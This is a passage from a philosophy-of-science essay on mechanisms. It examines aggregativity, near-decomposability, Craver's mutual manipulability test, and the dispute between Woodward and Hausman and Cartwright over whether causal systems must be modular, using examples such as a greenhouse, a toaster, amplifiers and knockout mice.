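- Rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for similar ones, leaves the property as it was.
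- Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of it.
- Splitting the system up and regrouping the pieces makes no difference.
- The parts do not help or hinder one another in ways that affect it.

Mass meets all four conditions, but few other properties do. Even volume fails, since salt water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fails the last condition because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would as separate molecules.

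Wimsatt's example of a chain of amplifiers shows how easily a property can seem aggregative when it isn't. If one amplifier doubles a signal and the next triples it, the signal comes out six times as strong, whichever comes first. The total amplification seems to meet the conditions for aggregativity, even though it is a product and not a sum. But this assumes that the amplifiers are connected in a single line. If some were connected side by side, their positions would matter. It also assumes that each amplifier multiplies every signal by the same factor. Real amplifiers do this only within a certain range, so their order can matter even in a single line. Wimsatt thought that scientists constantly make this kind of mistake by finding a way to divide a system that makes a property look like a simple sum under special conditions, and then forgetting those conditions.

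A property can also be aggregative under one division of a system but not another. If an amplifier is cut at random, the pieces don't amplify anything, so rules for combining amplifiers don't apply to them.

Wimsatt's *Aggregativity* treats emergence as the failure of these conditions. He notes that most scientists call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, which is compatible with explaining the property by those parts. Every mechanism whose organisation affects what it does has emergent properties in this sense.

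A decomposable system can have properties that are not aggregative, as the four rooms show. The total heat in the building is aggregative, because rearranging the starting temperatures would not change it. The way the temperatures change is not aggregative, because if rooms 2 and 3 exchanged their starting temperatures, the pairs would settle near 20 and 10 degrees instead of 25 and 5. Organisation matters to that outcome, but the building is exactly as decomposable after the exchange as before.

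Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, combined the two approaches into a scale. They drew on Simon, Wimsatt and the biologist Richard Levins. Levins had distinguished between heaps, engineers' circuits, and systems whose parts evolved together.

Aggregative systems, at one end of the scale, are an extreme form of what Bechtel and Richardson called simply decomposable systems. In an aggregative system, the arrangement of the parts makes no significant difference to the behaviour of the whole. Bechtel and Richardson thought that few interesting systems are strictly aggregative, though a flowing liquid or a moving herd may come close.

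The next type is component systems, which they identified with Simon's nearly decomposable ones. Organisation becomes crucial to what the whole does, but each part still works mainly by its own principles. An engineer can test a resistor on a bench and expect it to behave the same way in a circuit, because the other parts affect its input but not how it responds.

Integrated systems, which Bechtel and Richardson called "minimally decomposable", are at the far end. The organisation of the whole system helps to determine what each part does, often through feedback, and it may be hard to say what the parts are. Early in the twentieth century, biochemists described the reactions by which cells break down food as a simple sequence. They later discovered coenzymes, small molecules that link reactions and adjust the breakdown of food to the work the cell is doing. A biochemist who studied one reaction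 alone would miss this adjustment.

Wimsatt suggested measuring a system's place on such a scale by the ratio of interactions within its parts to interactions between them. In the building, that ratio is 100 to 1. Bechtel and Richardson pointed out that the measure would also estimate how wrong a scientist is likely to be if she treats the parts separately. The ratio is much harder to calculate for a cell than for a building, because a cell's interactions are of many kinds and have no obvious common unit.

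### Decomposition and localisation

Scientists seldom know where a system falls on this scale when they begin to study it. Bechtel and Richardson argued that scientists usually start by assuming it is decomposable, because the problem would otherwise be too large. In their example from genetics, ten genes each come in two versions. If the genes are inherited independently, a biologist can describe a population's genetic make-up with ten numbers, one for each gene. If they are not, she may need 1,023 numbers to track every combination.

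The assumption leads to two steps. *Decomposition* divides what the system does into a few simpler activities, which are assumed to have little effect on one another. *Localisation* then assigns each activity to some part of the system. Researchers often begin with the simplest version, in which one part does the whole job, such as a single brain region responsible for vision. They usually have to replace it with a version in which several parts do different jobs. Bechtel and Richardson called both steps heuristics, or rules of thumb that make a problem manageable but can fail. The failures can teach researchers more than the successes, because they reveal influences that the first model left out.

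A scientist can study a system from its parts upwards or from its behaviour downwards. Working upwards usually means disturbing the system, because we can't see what the parts contribute while it runs smoothly. Simon observed that a bridge in ordinary use is just a level surface, and that we learn about its materials only when someone overloads it. In an inhibitory experiment, a researcher removes or suppresses a part and looks for what goes wrong. In an excitatory experiment, she stimulates the part and looks for what increases.

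Neither result directly reveals what the part does. The psychologist Richard Gregory gave the example of a radio that starts to hum when someone takes out a resistor. The hum does not show that the resistor's job is to suppress humming. To learn what the resistor does in a working radio, one has to know how the rest of the circuit uses it. Combining several ways of disturbing the system helps, but Bechtel and Richardson thought that such evidence becomes compelling only together with an account of how the parts normally interact.

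Working downwards means guessing which activities could add up to the behaviour and then looking for parts that perform them. The guess can be wrong even if those activities would produce the behaviour, because the system may use different ones. In 1842 the chemist Justus Liebig worked out a complete scheme of animal nutrition from the chemical composition of food and waste. Because food is chemically more complex than waste, he assumed that animals only break substances down. His scheme fitted his data, but the physiologist Claude Bernard later showed that animals also build complex substances they need.

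Dividing a system's behaviour and dividing its material are separate tasks, and the results may not match. An airliner has to stay up, carry fuel and steer, and its large pieces include the wings, the body and the tail. The wings provide most of the lift, hold much of the fuel and, along with the tail, help to steer, so the jobs do not correspond one-to-one with the pieces. Similarly, psychologists divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval, but this division alone is no reason to expect three corresponding regions in the brain. Bechtel and Richardson allowed for this by letting a working part be spread throughout a system, as long as something in the system actually performs the activity.

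Either division can also be wrong even when the other is right. Researchers may draw a part's boundaries badly, or discover that what they took to be one activity is really two. Sometimes they have to redescribe the phenomenon before the parts and activities fit together.

*Decomposing complexity*, a thesis from the London School of Economics, examines how far these heuristics can be trusted in biochemistry. Biochemists often divide a pathway, or chain of reactions, into parts, analyse each in isolation and use the results to explain how the whole pathway changes over time. The thesis addresses a challenge from Bechtel and Richardson, who doubted that pathways have the kind of structure this strategy assumes. This doubt is strongest for behaviour over time, where feedback has the most opportunity to change what each part does.

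### Testing whether a part belongs to the mechanism

A good decomposition of a system will usually include parts that have nothing to do with the phenomenon. A car divides neatly into components, but the radio is not part of the mechanism that turns the wheels. In work published in 2005 and 2007, Craver proposed a test for telling the relevant parts from the rest, which he modelled on experiments in neuroscience. According to his *mutual manipulability* test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia sets it out, three things together are enough to show that something is a component of a mechanism:

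1. It is located within the system.
2. Some ideal intervention on what it does changes what the whole system does.
3. Some ideal intervention on what the whole system does changes what it does.

Calcium in a muscle cell passes the test for being a component of the mechanism of muscle contraction. It is inside the muscle, blocking its release stops the muscle from shortening, and making the muscle shorten, for example by asking someone to lift a weight, raises the amount of free calcium in the cells. A car's radio fails the test as a component of the mechanism that drives the car, because nothing one does to the radio affects how the engine turns the wheels.

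The two kinds of experiment check each other. Blood flow in the brain increases while a person solves a problem, but as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, that doesn't make the change in blood flow part of the explanation of how the person solves it. This case is difficult for supporters of the test, because cutting off the blood supply would certainly stop the person from solving the problem. They can reply that doing so is not an ideal intervention, because it starves every cell in the region. The case suggests that the test can mislead when the available interventions are crude.

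Craver offered the test as a sufficient but not necessary condition for relevance. He gave examples of parts that seem relevant but fail it, so failing the test doesn't prove that a part is irrelevant. A part with a backup can fail, for instance, because removing only one of the two may change nothing.

A deeper objection concerns what it means to intervene on a whole to change its parts. Intervention is a causal idea, but Craver denied that wholes and their parts cause changes in one another, since a muscle's shortening, for example, consists in what its parts do. No one can change what the muscle does without changing something inside it at the same time. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes more than one relevant variable at once, and interventions on a whole always seem to be fat-handed with respect to the parts. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued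 in 2016 that this makes the idea of mutual manipulability incoherent.

In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich answered by separating the evidence that something is a component from what makes it one. On their account, a component lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. Calcium belongs to the mechanism of shortening because the nerve signal affects the calcium and the calcium affects the filaments. Asking someone to lift a weight supplies the input and tests whether the calcium responds, while blocking the calcium tests whether the output depends on it. Both experiments test ordinary causes that come before their effects, and neither requires a whole to act on its own parts.

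This seems to rescue the experiments, and it doesn't require components to be easy to separate from one another. Calcium would still lie between the nerve signal and the shortening even if nobody could study it outside a muscle. But separability affects how easily researchers can discover a component's place in the mechanism. In a barely decomposable system, a change to one part soon changes many others, so a researcher who sees the output change may not be able to tell which of those changes caused it.

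## Modularity: changing one causal relation without disturbing the others

A leaking heart valve first changes how much blood the next chamber receives, which is compatible with modularity. The leak may later also change how that chamber responds to a given amount of blood, and this would violate modularity. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers distinguish these two kinds of change using **structural equations**, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes.

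### Replacing one equation

Suppose that sunlight warms a greenhouse, and that the plants inside grow faster with more light and with more warmth. Let X be the hours of sun per day, Y the number of degrees by which the greenhouse is warmer than the air outside, and Z the plants' growth in millimetres per week. A simple model has two equations:

- Y = 2X + U
- Z = X + 3Y + V

U stands for everything else that affects the temperature, and V for everything else that affects growth. If both are zero, five hours of sun make the greenhouse 10 degrees warmer than the air outside, and the plants grow 35 millimetres. Each equation has causes on the right and their effect on the left. Rearranging the first one to give X in terms of Y would be mathematically valid, but it would get the causal order wrong, because warming a greenhouse does not make the sun shine for longer.

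Suppose a gardener installs a cooling unit that holds the greenhouse at 4 degrees above the air outside. To represent this, we replace the equation for Y with Y = 4 and leave the equation for Z alone. With five hours of sun, the plants now grow 5 + 12 = 17 millimetres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined interventions this way, as replacing one equation while keeping the others. The greenhouse is modular in this respect if the equation for Z still holds with the unit running. If the cooler air made the plants less responsive to light, the coefficient of X in that equation would change, and modularity would fail.

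Not every way of cooling the greenhouse would count as an intervention. In Woodward's version, a cooling unit has to meet four requirements if we want to use it to find out whether temperature affects growth:

1. It alone determines the temperature, so sunlight no longer has any influence on it.
2. It does not affect growth by another route, such as drying out the soil.
3. Nothing that affects growth by another route causes it to run. A unit that switched itself on only when it was cloudy would fail, because the plants would be getting less light at the same time.
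4. It leaves the other causes of growth as they were.

Some philosophers also allow "soft" interventions, which add an influence without removing the existing ones. An example is a heater that, on randomly chosen days, adds two degrees to whatever the sun supplies.

Interventions can distinguish between models that fit the same observations. If we substitute the equation for Y into the equation for Z, we get Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. Together with the equation for Y, this new equation fits every record of an undisturbed greenhouse exactly as well as the original pair. But if we read the new equation causally, temperature has no effect on growth, so the plants should still grow 35 millimetres with the cooling unit running.

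The 7 in the new equation comes from 1 + 3 × 2, and the 2 comes from the relation between sunlight and temperature. If the gardener fitted better glass, so that each hour of sun warmed the greenhouse by 3 degrees instead of 2, the 7 would have to become 10. The rewritten model therefore fails modularity, although the greenhouse may be modular. So when changing one equation forces a change in another, the reason may be how the equations are written rather than how the mechanism works.

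### Woodward's condition on models of mechanisms

Woodward relied on this possibility in 2002 when he brought modularity into the debate about mechanisms. He proposed a necessary condition for a model of a mechanism to be acceptable, with four parts:

1. The model describes an organised set of parts.
2. A generalisation describes how each part behaves, and it continues to hold under some interventions.
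3. The generalisations for the different parts are "independently changeable".
4. The model lets us work out how the mechanism's output would vary if we changed the input to a part or changed the part itself.

Most New Mechanists would accept the requirement for organised parts, and by 2002 Glennan had adopted something close to the requirement about interventions. The requirement that parts be independently changeable was new, and it is needed to work out the effect of changing a part. If altering one part also altered the rules for the others in unknown ways, a scientist who knew the part's new behaviour still couldn't calculate what the whole would do.

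Woodward's main example was a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls the block down the slope with a force of mg sin θ, where m is its mass, g is the strength of gravity and θ is the angle of the slope. Friction resists with a force of μN, where N is the force pressing the block against the slope and μ depends on how rough the surfaces are. The block's acceleration is therefore g sin θ − μg cos θ. On a slope of 30 degrees with μ at 0.2, that is about 3.2 metres per second squared.

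Greasing the slope so that μ falls to 0.1 raises the acceleration to about 4.1, and the rule for gravity stays the same. Moving the slope to the Moon lowers the acceleration to about 0.5. The block presses less hard on the slope, so there is less friction, but friction is still μ times N. The friction rule stays the same only because we treat N as a separate variable. If we wrote friction as μmg cos θ, g would appear in the rules for both forces, and moving the slope to the Moon would seem to change both.

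Woodward required only that independent changes be possible in principle. If changing the generalisation for one part always changed the generalisation for another, he took this as a sign that the proposed decomposition was wrong. It seems to follow that a system without any modular decomposition could not be acceptably modelled as a mechanism, which makes the condition much more demanding than Glennan's definition.

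The modularity condition fits some of the best work in molecular biology. In the bacterial system that controls lactose digestion, one gene makes a repressor and other genes make the digestive enzymes. Some mutant bacteria cannot make the repressor but have normal enzyme genes. They make the full amount of enzyme whether or not lactose is present, as we would expect if the mutation did not change how the enzyme genes work.

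Woodward also described bacteria with faults in both the repressor gene and the gene for a particular enzyme, which make none of that enzyme. When researchers introduce a piece of chromosome with working copies of both genes, the bacteria make the enzyme for a while and then stop, presumably because enough repressor has built up to block the gene. If lactose instead switched the enzyme genes on directly, the mutants without a repressor should not have made enzymes when lactose was absent. The experiments could distinguish between the two models because researchers could alter one gene at a time.

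### Is modularity part of causation?

Woodward's condition concerns models of mechanisms. Three years earlier, he and the philosopher Daniel Hausman had defended modularity more generally, arguing that it is closely connected to what causation is. They started from the view that changing a cause is a way of changing its effects. Suppose that every attempt to set the temperature of the greenhouse also changed how the plants responded to light. The plants might then grow differently even if warmth itself had no effect on their growth. The experiment can show what temperature does only if the other relations stay the same.

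Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, used this idea to defend the *causal Markov condition*, which many methods of causal inference assume. According to this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its own effects. For example, low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. Once we know the air pressure, reading the barometer should not help us further in predicting the storm.

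Roughly, the argument is that if barometer readings differ between days with the same air pressure, something else must be responsible, such as a needle that sometimes sticks. As long as the sticking has no connection with the weather, it works like an intervention on the barometer. If storms still varied with the readings on those days, we would have to conclude that barometers cause storms. Since barometers don't cause storms, the readings and the storms must be unrelated on those days, as the Markov condition requires.

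Hausman and Woodward concluded that anyone who gives up the Markov condition must also give up the view that causes are means of changing their effects. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright attacked the argument. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward acknowledged that she had exposed "gaps and difficulties" in it and rebuilt its central part. In a second 2004 paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, they argued that violations of the condition would also violate a widely shared expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously.

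In *The Manipulated Mechanism*, Goodman-Wilson (2011) defends modularity on the narrower ground that experiments need it. He starts from two assumptions. The first is that if A causes B and the two are correlated, the correlation will survive when an experimenter manipulates A. The second is that if A and B are correlated but neither causes the other, manipulating either one will make the correlation disappear. Goodman-Wilson treats the second as the most basic form of modularity. If it failed, a researcher would find causal relations where there were none, and she would have reason to doubt every causal link in her models. If only the first failed, she would miss some causal relations but could still trust the ones she had found.

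These arguments show why experimenters want modularity and why they must assume something like it when interpreting their results. But they don't quite show that causation requires modularity, because someone can accept that any relation that passes a manipulation test is causal and still deny that every causal relation could pass one.

### Cartwright's toaster

In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) described a modular system as one in which each effect has "one cause all its own", a cause that affects it and no other effect in the system. In the greenhouse model, U is such a cause for temperature and V is one for growth. She also required these causes to vary independently of one another. She called linear systems of this kind "epistemically convenient" because they make randomised experiments easier, but she argued that many causal systems are not like this.

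Cartwright's example was a well-made toaster. Heat makes a sensor expand until it touches a plate, which completes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls back a catch, freeing a lever that pushes the rack open and breaks the circuit. Cartwright asked where we could find a cause that affects the rack and nothing else. The lever clearly causes the rack to move, but bolts join the two, so as long as the toaster is intact, the lever's movement completely determines the rack's.

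Hausman answered cases like this by arguing that two effects may share their most obvious cause, but each also depends on background factors, and they are unlikely to share all of those. For example, the rack can't move without its bolts, but the circuit doesn't need them. Cartwright replied that the bolts explain why the toaster works by the laws it does, and are not another cause operating within it. She added that all toasters built to this design have their bolts in place. If we consider only those toasters, the bolts don't vary, so they can't supply the independent variation that modularity was supposed to guarantee.

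She also thought that universal modularity had strange consequences. Whether the lever moves the rack would depend partly on how the lever came to move, though one would expect it to depend only on the lever and the rack. And it would seem impossible to build a bomb that nobody could defuse. If a device were sealed in a vacuum so that no one could affect one step inside without affecting all of them, a defender of universal modularity would have to say either that the device cannot exist or that its steps do not cause one another.

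Cartwright suspected that modularity's defenders had turned a convenient test for causation into part of its meaning, and she argued that the test is less special than it looks. Suppose that a gardener has only a heater that also dries the air. Each degree of warming adds 3 millimetres of growth, but the dryness reduces growth by 1, so she observes a gain of 2. If she knows the effect of the dryness from another experiment, she can still work out that warming alone adds 3. Using a heater with no side effect would require the same kind of knowledge, because she would have to know that the side effect was zero.

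Medical researchers are often in the gardener's position. Giving patients a drug can also make them feel cared for, which may help them recover. Researchers usually give other patients a dummy treatment and compare the two groups, rather than look for a way to give the drug without this effect. Cartwright took this as evidence that scientists regularly learn about causes without being able to change each one separately.

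### One coefficient in two equations

The toaster lacks a separate cause for the rack, but a device can also fail to be modular because one physical feature fixes several of its causal relations. Cartwright made this point elsewhere with a carburettor, the part of an older petrol engine that mixes fuel with air. The shape of a single chamber helps determine several relations among the quantities inside it, so reshaping the chamber to change one relation will change others too.

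A simplified toaster shows the problem in equations. Suppose that the lever turns on a pivot, and that the rack and one half of the switch both sit at its free end. If the lever has length L and turns through a small angle A, its free end moves a distance of about L × A. Let R be the distance the rack moves, and let S be the gap that opens in the switch:

- R = L × A
- S = L × A

With a lever of 10 centimetres and an angle of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), both distances are 2 centimetres. A 15-centimetre lever would move the rack 3 centimetres for the same turn, but it would also widen the gap in the switch to 3 centimetres. Any change to L changes both equations.

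Hausman and Woodward's version of modularity allows a direct reply, because it concerns setting variables, not altering coefficients. To set R at 3, we replace the equation for R with R = 3 and keep S = L × A. An engineer could do this by unbolting the rack and holding it in place while the lever turned. The lever's length would stay the same, and the switch would open by 2 centimetres. Fitting a longer lever is not an intervention on the rack, because it affects the switch by a route that doesn't go through the rack.

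### How much of the objection survives

This reply seems to answer the objection about the shared coefficient. Cartwright could answer that a toaster with a loose rack no longer has the design she was asking about. But scientists often learn how something works by disconnecting part of it. In a nerve cell, the voltage across the membrane affects the current, and the current changes the voltage. In work published in 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen value. As Goodman-Wilson describes, the clamp broke the feedback loops so that they could measure accurately. In terms of structural equations, they replaced the equation for the voltage and studied the others.

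Woodward's 2002 condition is more vulnerable to the objection, because it requires that the generalisations themselves be changeable. Greasing the slope changes a coefficient, which he counted as the right kind of change. He could reply that the condition requires only *some* way of changing one generalisation alone. For example, an engineer could put a springy joint between the lever and the rack, so that the rack moved half as far and the switch opened as before. But the joint is a new part, and Woodward's condition does not settle whether she has changed one relation in the old mechanism or built a different mechanism.

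The sealed device raises the question of what "possible in principle" means. According to Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal claim can make sense even if nobody can carry out the intervention, as long as there is a fact about what would happen if it took place. An engineer can know that cutting a certain wire would stop a bomb even if nobody can reach the wire, so the bomb that can't be defused is a weak counterexample.

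However, this defence could make modularity too easy to satisfy, because we can always write down a new value for a variable. An example in the encyclopedia entry is a variable for whether an animal is a kitten or a lizard, with an equation linking it to whether the animal is warm-blooded. We can change the variable's value from lizard to kitten on paper, but we have no coherent idea of what it would be to change a lizard into a kitten. If replacing equations on paper were enough, almost any set of equations would count as modular, but some systems may not if modularity also requires a coherent account of how the change could come about.

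The heart poses a harder problem for Hausman and Woodward than a shared coefficient does. Suppose that the amount of blood a heart chamber pumps out is k times the amount it takes in. A surgeon could, in principle, make a valve leak without touching the chamber's muscle, but k would fall as the muscle weakened under the extra load. Setting one variable would then have changed the relation between two others. One could restore modularity by treating k as a variable and adding an equation for how it responds to load. This would improve the model, and it is the kind of repair that Woodward's remark about wrong decompositions suggests. But if defenders of modularity can answer every failure by adding variables, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against their view.

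Cartwright's central claim therefore seems to survive, because the lever moves the rack whether or not anything else can move it. Her title, *Modularity: It Can—and Generally Does—Fail*, suggests that modularity usually fails, but one toaster and a few imagined devices can show only that it sometimes does.

Woodward's later work suggests a less ambitious way to defend independence. In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward describe features of the actual world that make successful causal reasoning possible, including the statistical independence of many variables. According to *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, a summary for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, they do not present such features as part of the concept of causation. If we treated modularity the same way, we would expect to find it in some systems and not in others. Woodward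 (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, had already allowed that many biological systems may need relatively "non-mechanical" explanations. Peter Menzies, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Daniel Steel have also written about whether mechanisms have to be modular.

### Other things called modularity

Several fields use the word "modularity" for properties that have little to do with replacing equations, and Goodman-Wilson warns that the shared name has caused confusion. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor described mental modules as specialised systems that work quickly and automatically and have little access to information in the rest of the mind. In some visual illusions, for example, two equally long lines can still look unequal after a person has measured them, apparently because the visual system can't use the result.

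A Fodorian module need not be causally modular. A person's beliefs could have no effect on their visual system, even if nobody could change one of that system's internal processes without changing the rest. Conversely, a mental process could draw on everything a person knew and still have steps that a researcher could alter without altering the others. Developmental biologists use "module" in another sense, for parts of an embryo, such as a limb bud, that develop largely independently of the rest.

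Psychologists also draw diagrams in which boxes stand for stages of a mental process and arrows show the flow of information. Woodward noted that they often assume the parts must be "separately modifiable", which is close to causal modularity. He thought they rarely gave convincing evidence that the parts in their diagrams met this standard, and he saw this as a reason to doubt that such diagrams describe genuine mechanisms.

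Some machine-learning researchers call a neural network modular if it relies on different parts for different inputs, such as one group of units for French sentences and another for arithmetic. This is better described as **selective use of parts**, and it doesn't guarantee causal modularity. Both groups might depend on the same stored numbers, in which case an engineer who adjusted those numbers to change how the network handled French would also change its arithmetic. A mechanical adding machine can be causally modular without using its parts selectively. Every wheel may turn in every long sum, but a mechanic can replace one wheel without changing how the others respond when turned.

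## Which condition, if either, belongs in the definition

Philosophers often treat near-decomposability and causal modularity as almost the same thing. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Evolution and modularity*, call them closely related, and Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, writes that one approximates the other. Woodward distinguished them in a footnote in 2013 but left open how they are connected. A system can meet either condition without meeting the other, so each would need its own argument for being added to the definition of a mechanism.

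### Four versions of one device

Suppose a box contains four amplifiers. Each puts out 1 volt plus a fraction of the voltage of each of the other three. I call these fractions gains, and there are 12 of them, three for each amplifier.

In one version of the box, every gain is 0.2 and has its own dial. All four amplifiers settle at 2.5 volts, because 1 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 2.5. If an engineer holds amplifier 1 at zero, the other three fall to about 1.67 volts, which she can calculate from their unchanged equations. She can also turn any dial without affecting the other 11 gains. This version is modular, but it isn't nearly decomposable, because the links between groups of amplifiers are as strong as the links within them, however she groups them.

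She can make the box nearly decomposable by turning the dials. Suppose amplifiers 1 and 2 respond to each other with a gain of 0.58, amplifiers 3 and 4 do the same, and every other gain is 0.01. All four still settle at 2.5 volts. If she then holds amplifier 1 at zero, amplifier 2 falls to about 1.05 volts, but amplifiers 3 and 4 fall only to about 2.41. The dials are still separate, so this version meets both conditions.

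Now suppose she replaces the two strong dials in each pair with a metal strip whose width sets both gains. The links between the pairs are as weak as before, so the box is still nearly decomposable, but it is no longer modular. If she halves the width of the strip between amplifiers 1 and 2, she may think she has halved only amplifier 1's response to amplifier 2 and expect amplifier 2 to settle at about 1.99 volts. It will settle at about 1.48 volts, because she has also halved its response to amplifier 1. The other pair will hardly change, staying at about 2.45 volts.

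Finally, she could set every gain back to 0.2 and let one strip control all 12. That version meets neither condition.

| | Each gain has its own dial | One strip sets several gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Two strong pairs with weak links between them** | Nearly decomposable and modular | Nearly decomposable but not modular |
| **All links equally strong** | Modular but not nearly decomposable | Neither |

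The strip violates Woodward's 2002 condition but not the version of modularity that concerns setting variables, because the engineer can still hold one amplifier's voltage fixed without touching the strip. It would violate that version too only if holding the voltage fixed disturbed the strip, perhaps by bending it.

Boone suggests that a system made of discrete subsystems will also be causally modular. If you lose a few fingers, you will type badly, but you can still run and digest food. This seems right about hands and legs, but it leaves open whether the relations *inside* a hand are modular. Modularity isn't guaranteed even between subsystems, because weak links limit only the influence that travels along them. If a single strip ran through both pairs of amplifiers, trimming it would change how both pairs worked, even if the signals between the pairs stayed weak.

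### The case for requiring modularity

In 2012 the philosopher Peter Menzies argued that Carl Craver had described how a mechanism's parts are arranged in space and time but had said too little about how they are organised causally. Menzies proposed to fill this gap with structural equations. Cartwright, in *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, quotes his definition of a mechanism's causal structure as "a set of modular subcapacities" that together produce the relation we want to explain. A subcapacity is a smaller causal relation. In a doorbell, for example, pressing the button closes a circuit, the closed circuit moves a hammer, and the hammer rings the bell. Substituting each relation into the next gives the relation between the button and the ringing, and on Menzies's view this is how the mechanism explains it. The smaller relations have to be modular because moving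 the hammer by hand shows whether it rings the bell only if doing so leaves the other relations unchanged.

Menzies thought that a chain of causes was not enough for a mechanism. Suppose an enemy pushes a boulder towards a walker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The push causes the ducking and the ducking causes the survival, but the walker would also have survived without the push. Menzies concluded that the chain is not a mechanism by which pushing boulders causes people to survive.

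According to Shimizu's Japanese summary of the article, Menzies also thought that modularity probably does not hold in every domain. He ended by asking where we can assume it, and whether it is an *a priori* requirement on causation or only a default.

Jaakko Kuorikoski and Samuli Pöyhönen gave a more general argument in 2013. They hold that we understand a system if we can correctly answer questions about what would happen if parts of it were different. We can't answer such questions if a local change alters other relations in ways that our model leaves out. They conclude that an explanation requires modularity in the model and matching modularity in the system, because without it we couldn't work out what difference each part makes.

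Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's example is Robby, a simulated robot that collects cans on a grid of 100 squares. Robby can detect only what is in its own square and the four adjacent ones, and 243 rules determine its next move. A program that imitates evolution scores many sets of rules, combines the best ones and introduces random changes. After about 800 generations, the best sets began to outscore one that a human had designed, and they eventually reached 480 points to its 440. One successful Robby sometimes leaves a can in place, where it serves as a marker while Robby collects others nearby. It also tends to follow the walls when much of the grid is empty. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen found that these strategies were so entangled that nobody could alter one without altering the other.

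This is probably not a failure of modularity in Woodward's sense. A programmer can rewrite any of the 243 rules and leave the other 242 as they are. The change affects how much the other rules contribute to the score, but modularity allows this kind of interaction. Woodward gives the example of a match that lights only if there is oxygen. Oxygen changes the effect of striking the match, but soaking the match doesn't change how a fire, once lit, boils a kettle. Robby seems closer to the box with 12 separate dials, which is modular but lacks near decomposability. Anyone can also run the simulation to find out what a new rule would do, and Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accept that a person with a computer could understand a system too complicated for a person alone.

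The general argument has a similar weakness. An engineer who knows that one strip sets two gains can correctly predict that amplifier 2 will settle at 1.48 volts. She would be wrong only if her model omitted the strip. Understanding therefore seems to require only that we can keep track of a change's side effects. The argument is more persuasive about separate contributions. If nobody could change amplifier 1's response without also changing amplifier 2's, we couldn't learn from experiments on the strip alone how much each response contributed to the final voltage.

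### What the equations leave out

Cartwright answered Menzies with the example of a pencil sharpener drawn by the cartoonist Rube Goldberg. Flying a kite opens the door of a cage, and hungry moths escape and eat a flannel shirt. As the shirt gets lighter, a shoe it was balancing comes down on a switch. After several more steps, a woodpecker sharpens a pencil by pecking it. The machine's equations are simple ones, such as "the door opens if the kite flies" and "the moths escape if the door opens."

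Such equations let someone in a hurry work out that lifting the cage off the woodpecker will sharpen the pencil without the kite. But they leave out the strings and pulleys that make them true, and indefinitely many machines could satisfy the same equations. Cartwright imagines flying the kite and finding that the door stays shut because a pulley has split. To know where to look, she has to know how the parts fit together.

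She therefore distinguishes between a mechanism and the causal regularities it produces when it runs. In her view, Menzies's equations describe the regularities. She calls his modularity requirement "far too strong", because it implies that it must be possible to intervene on anything that counts as a cause. But her main objection would apply even if every system were modular.

Cartwright concedes that we could add the missing information to the equations. We could include a variable that equals 1 when the machine is in working order and 0 when it isn't, or replace "the kite flies" with "a kite flies on a string that runs under a low pulley, over a high one and on to a cage door". But most of the explanation would then be in the description of the variable. The variable would also be harder to measure, because anyone can see whether a kite is flying, but few people know what its string is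 tied to.

She sees the same problem in public policy. Several agencies publish lists of policies that "work", based on trials in a few places. A kind of policing that reduced burglary in one city will reduce it in another only if the second city has an underlying structure that supports the same causal relation. A list that omits this structure gives a police chief little reason to expect the same result.

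This is a good reason not to replace Glennan's definition with a set of modular equations. His definition already requires parts and organisation, which Cartwright finds missing from such equations. On Menzies's account, any variable on the path from input to output belongs to the mechanism, and a list of such variables need not show what the thing is made of. However, one could accept Cartwright's answer and still add modularity to Glennan's definition. The main objection to adding it comes from biology.

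### Genes that seem to make no difference

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell argued in 2008 and 2009 that many complex biological systems are not modular. Her evidence came from gene knockouts, in which researchers replace a gene in mouse stem cells with non-functional DNA and breed mice that lack the working gene. Boone reports Mitchell's figures, which show that up to 30% of knockouts have little or no visible effect, though one would expect mice lacking a gene that matters to differ from others. Other estimates are between 10% and 15%.

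One possible explanation is that a backup gene takes over. Woodward points out that this is compatible with modularity. Researchers can knock out the main gene, vary the backup and see what happens to the trait. They assume that the knockout hasn't changed how the backup affects the trait, and there is usually no reason to doubt this.

Mitchell was more interested in cases where the trait survives after researchers knock out every copy of the gene. She suggested that the remaining genes may interact in new ways that make up for the loss. The geneticist Ralph Greenspan drew a hypothetical network of this kind, in which removing one gene creates some links elsewhere and destroys others. If real networks behave like this, a researcher who removes a gene to find out what it does will be studying a different network from the one she started with. Woodward accepts that the original description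 of Greenspan's network would be non-modular to that extent.

Boone replies that the lack of a visible effect is weak evidence of reorganisation, because researchers may have missed the effect. Mice without the MC5-R gene seemed normal in a wide range of tests until researchers made some of them swim in a stress test and noticed that they took unusually long to dry. Their coats held nearly twice as much water as those of other mice, because certain glands weren't working properly. In its first few years, the German Mouse Clinic, which uses standardised tests, examined more than 80 lines of knockout mice and found previously unknown traits in 95% of them.

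Boone also argues that feedback can look like a failure of modularity. A spider that loses a leg walks badly at first, because it still moves the remaining legs as if it had all eight. At this stage the other causal relations are intact, and a biologist can see what the missing leg contributed. The spider later learns to coordinate its legs differently, and these changes are effects of the loss.

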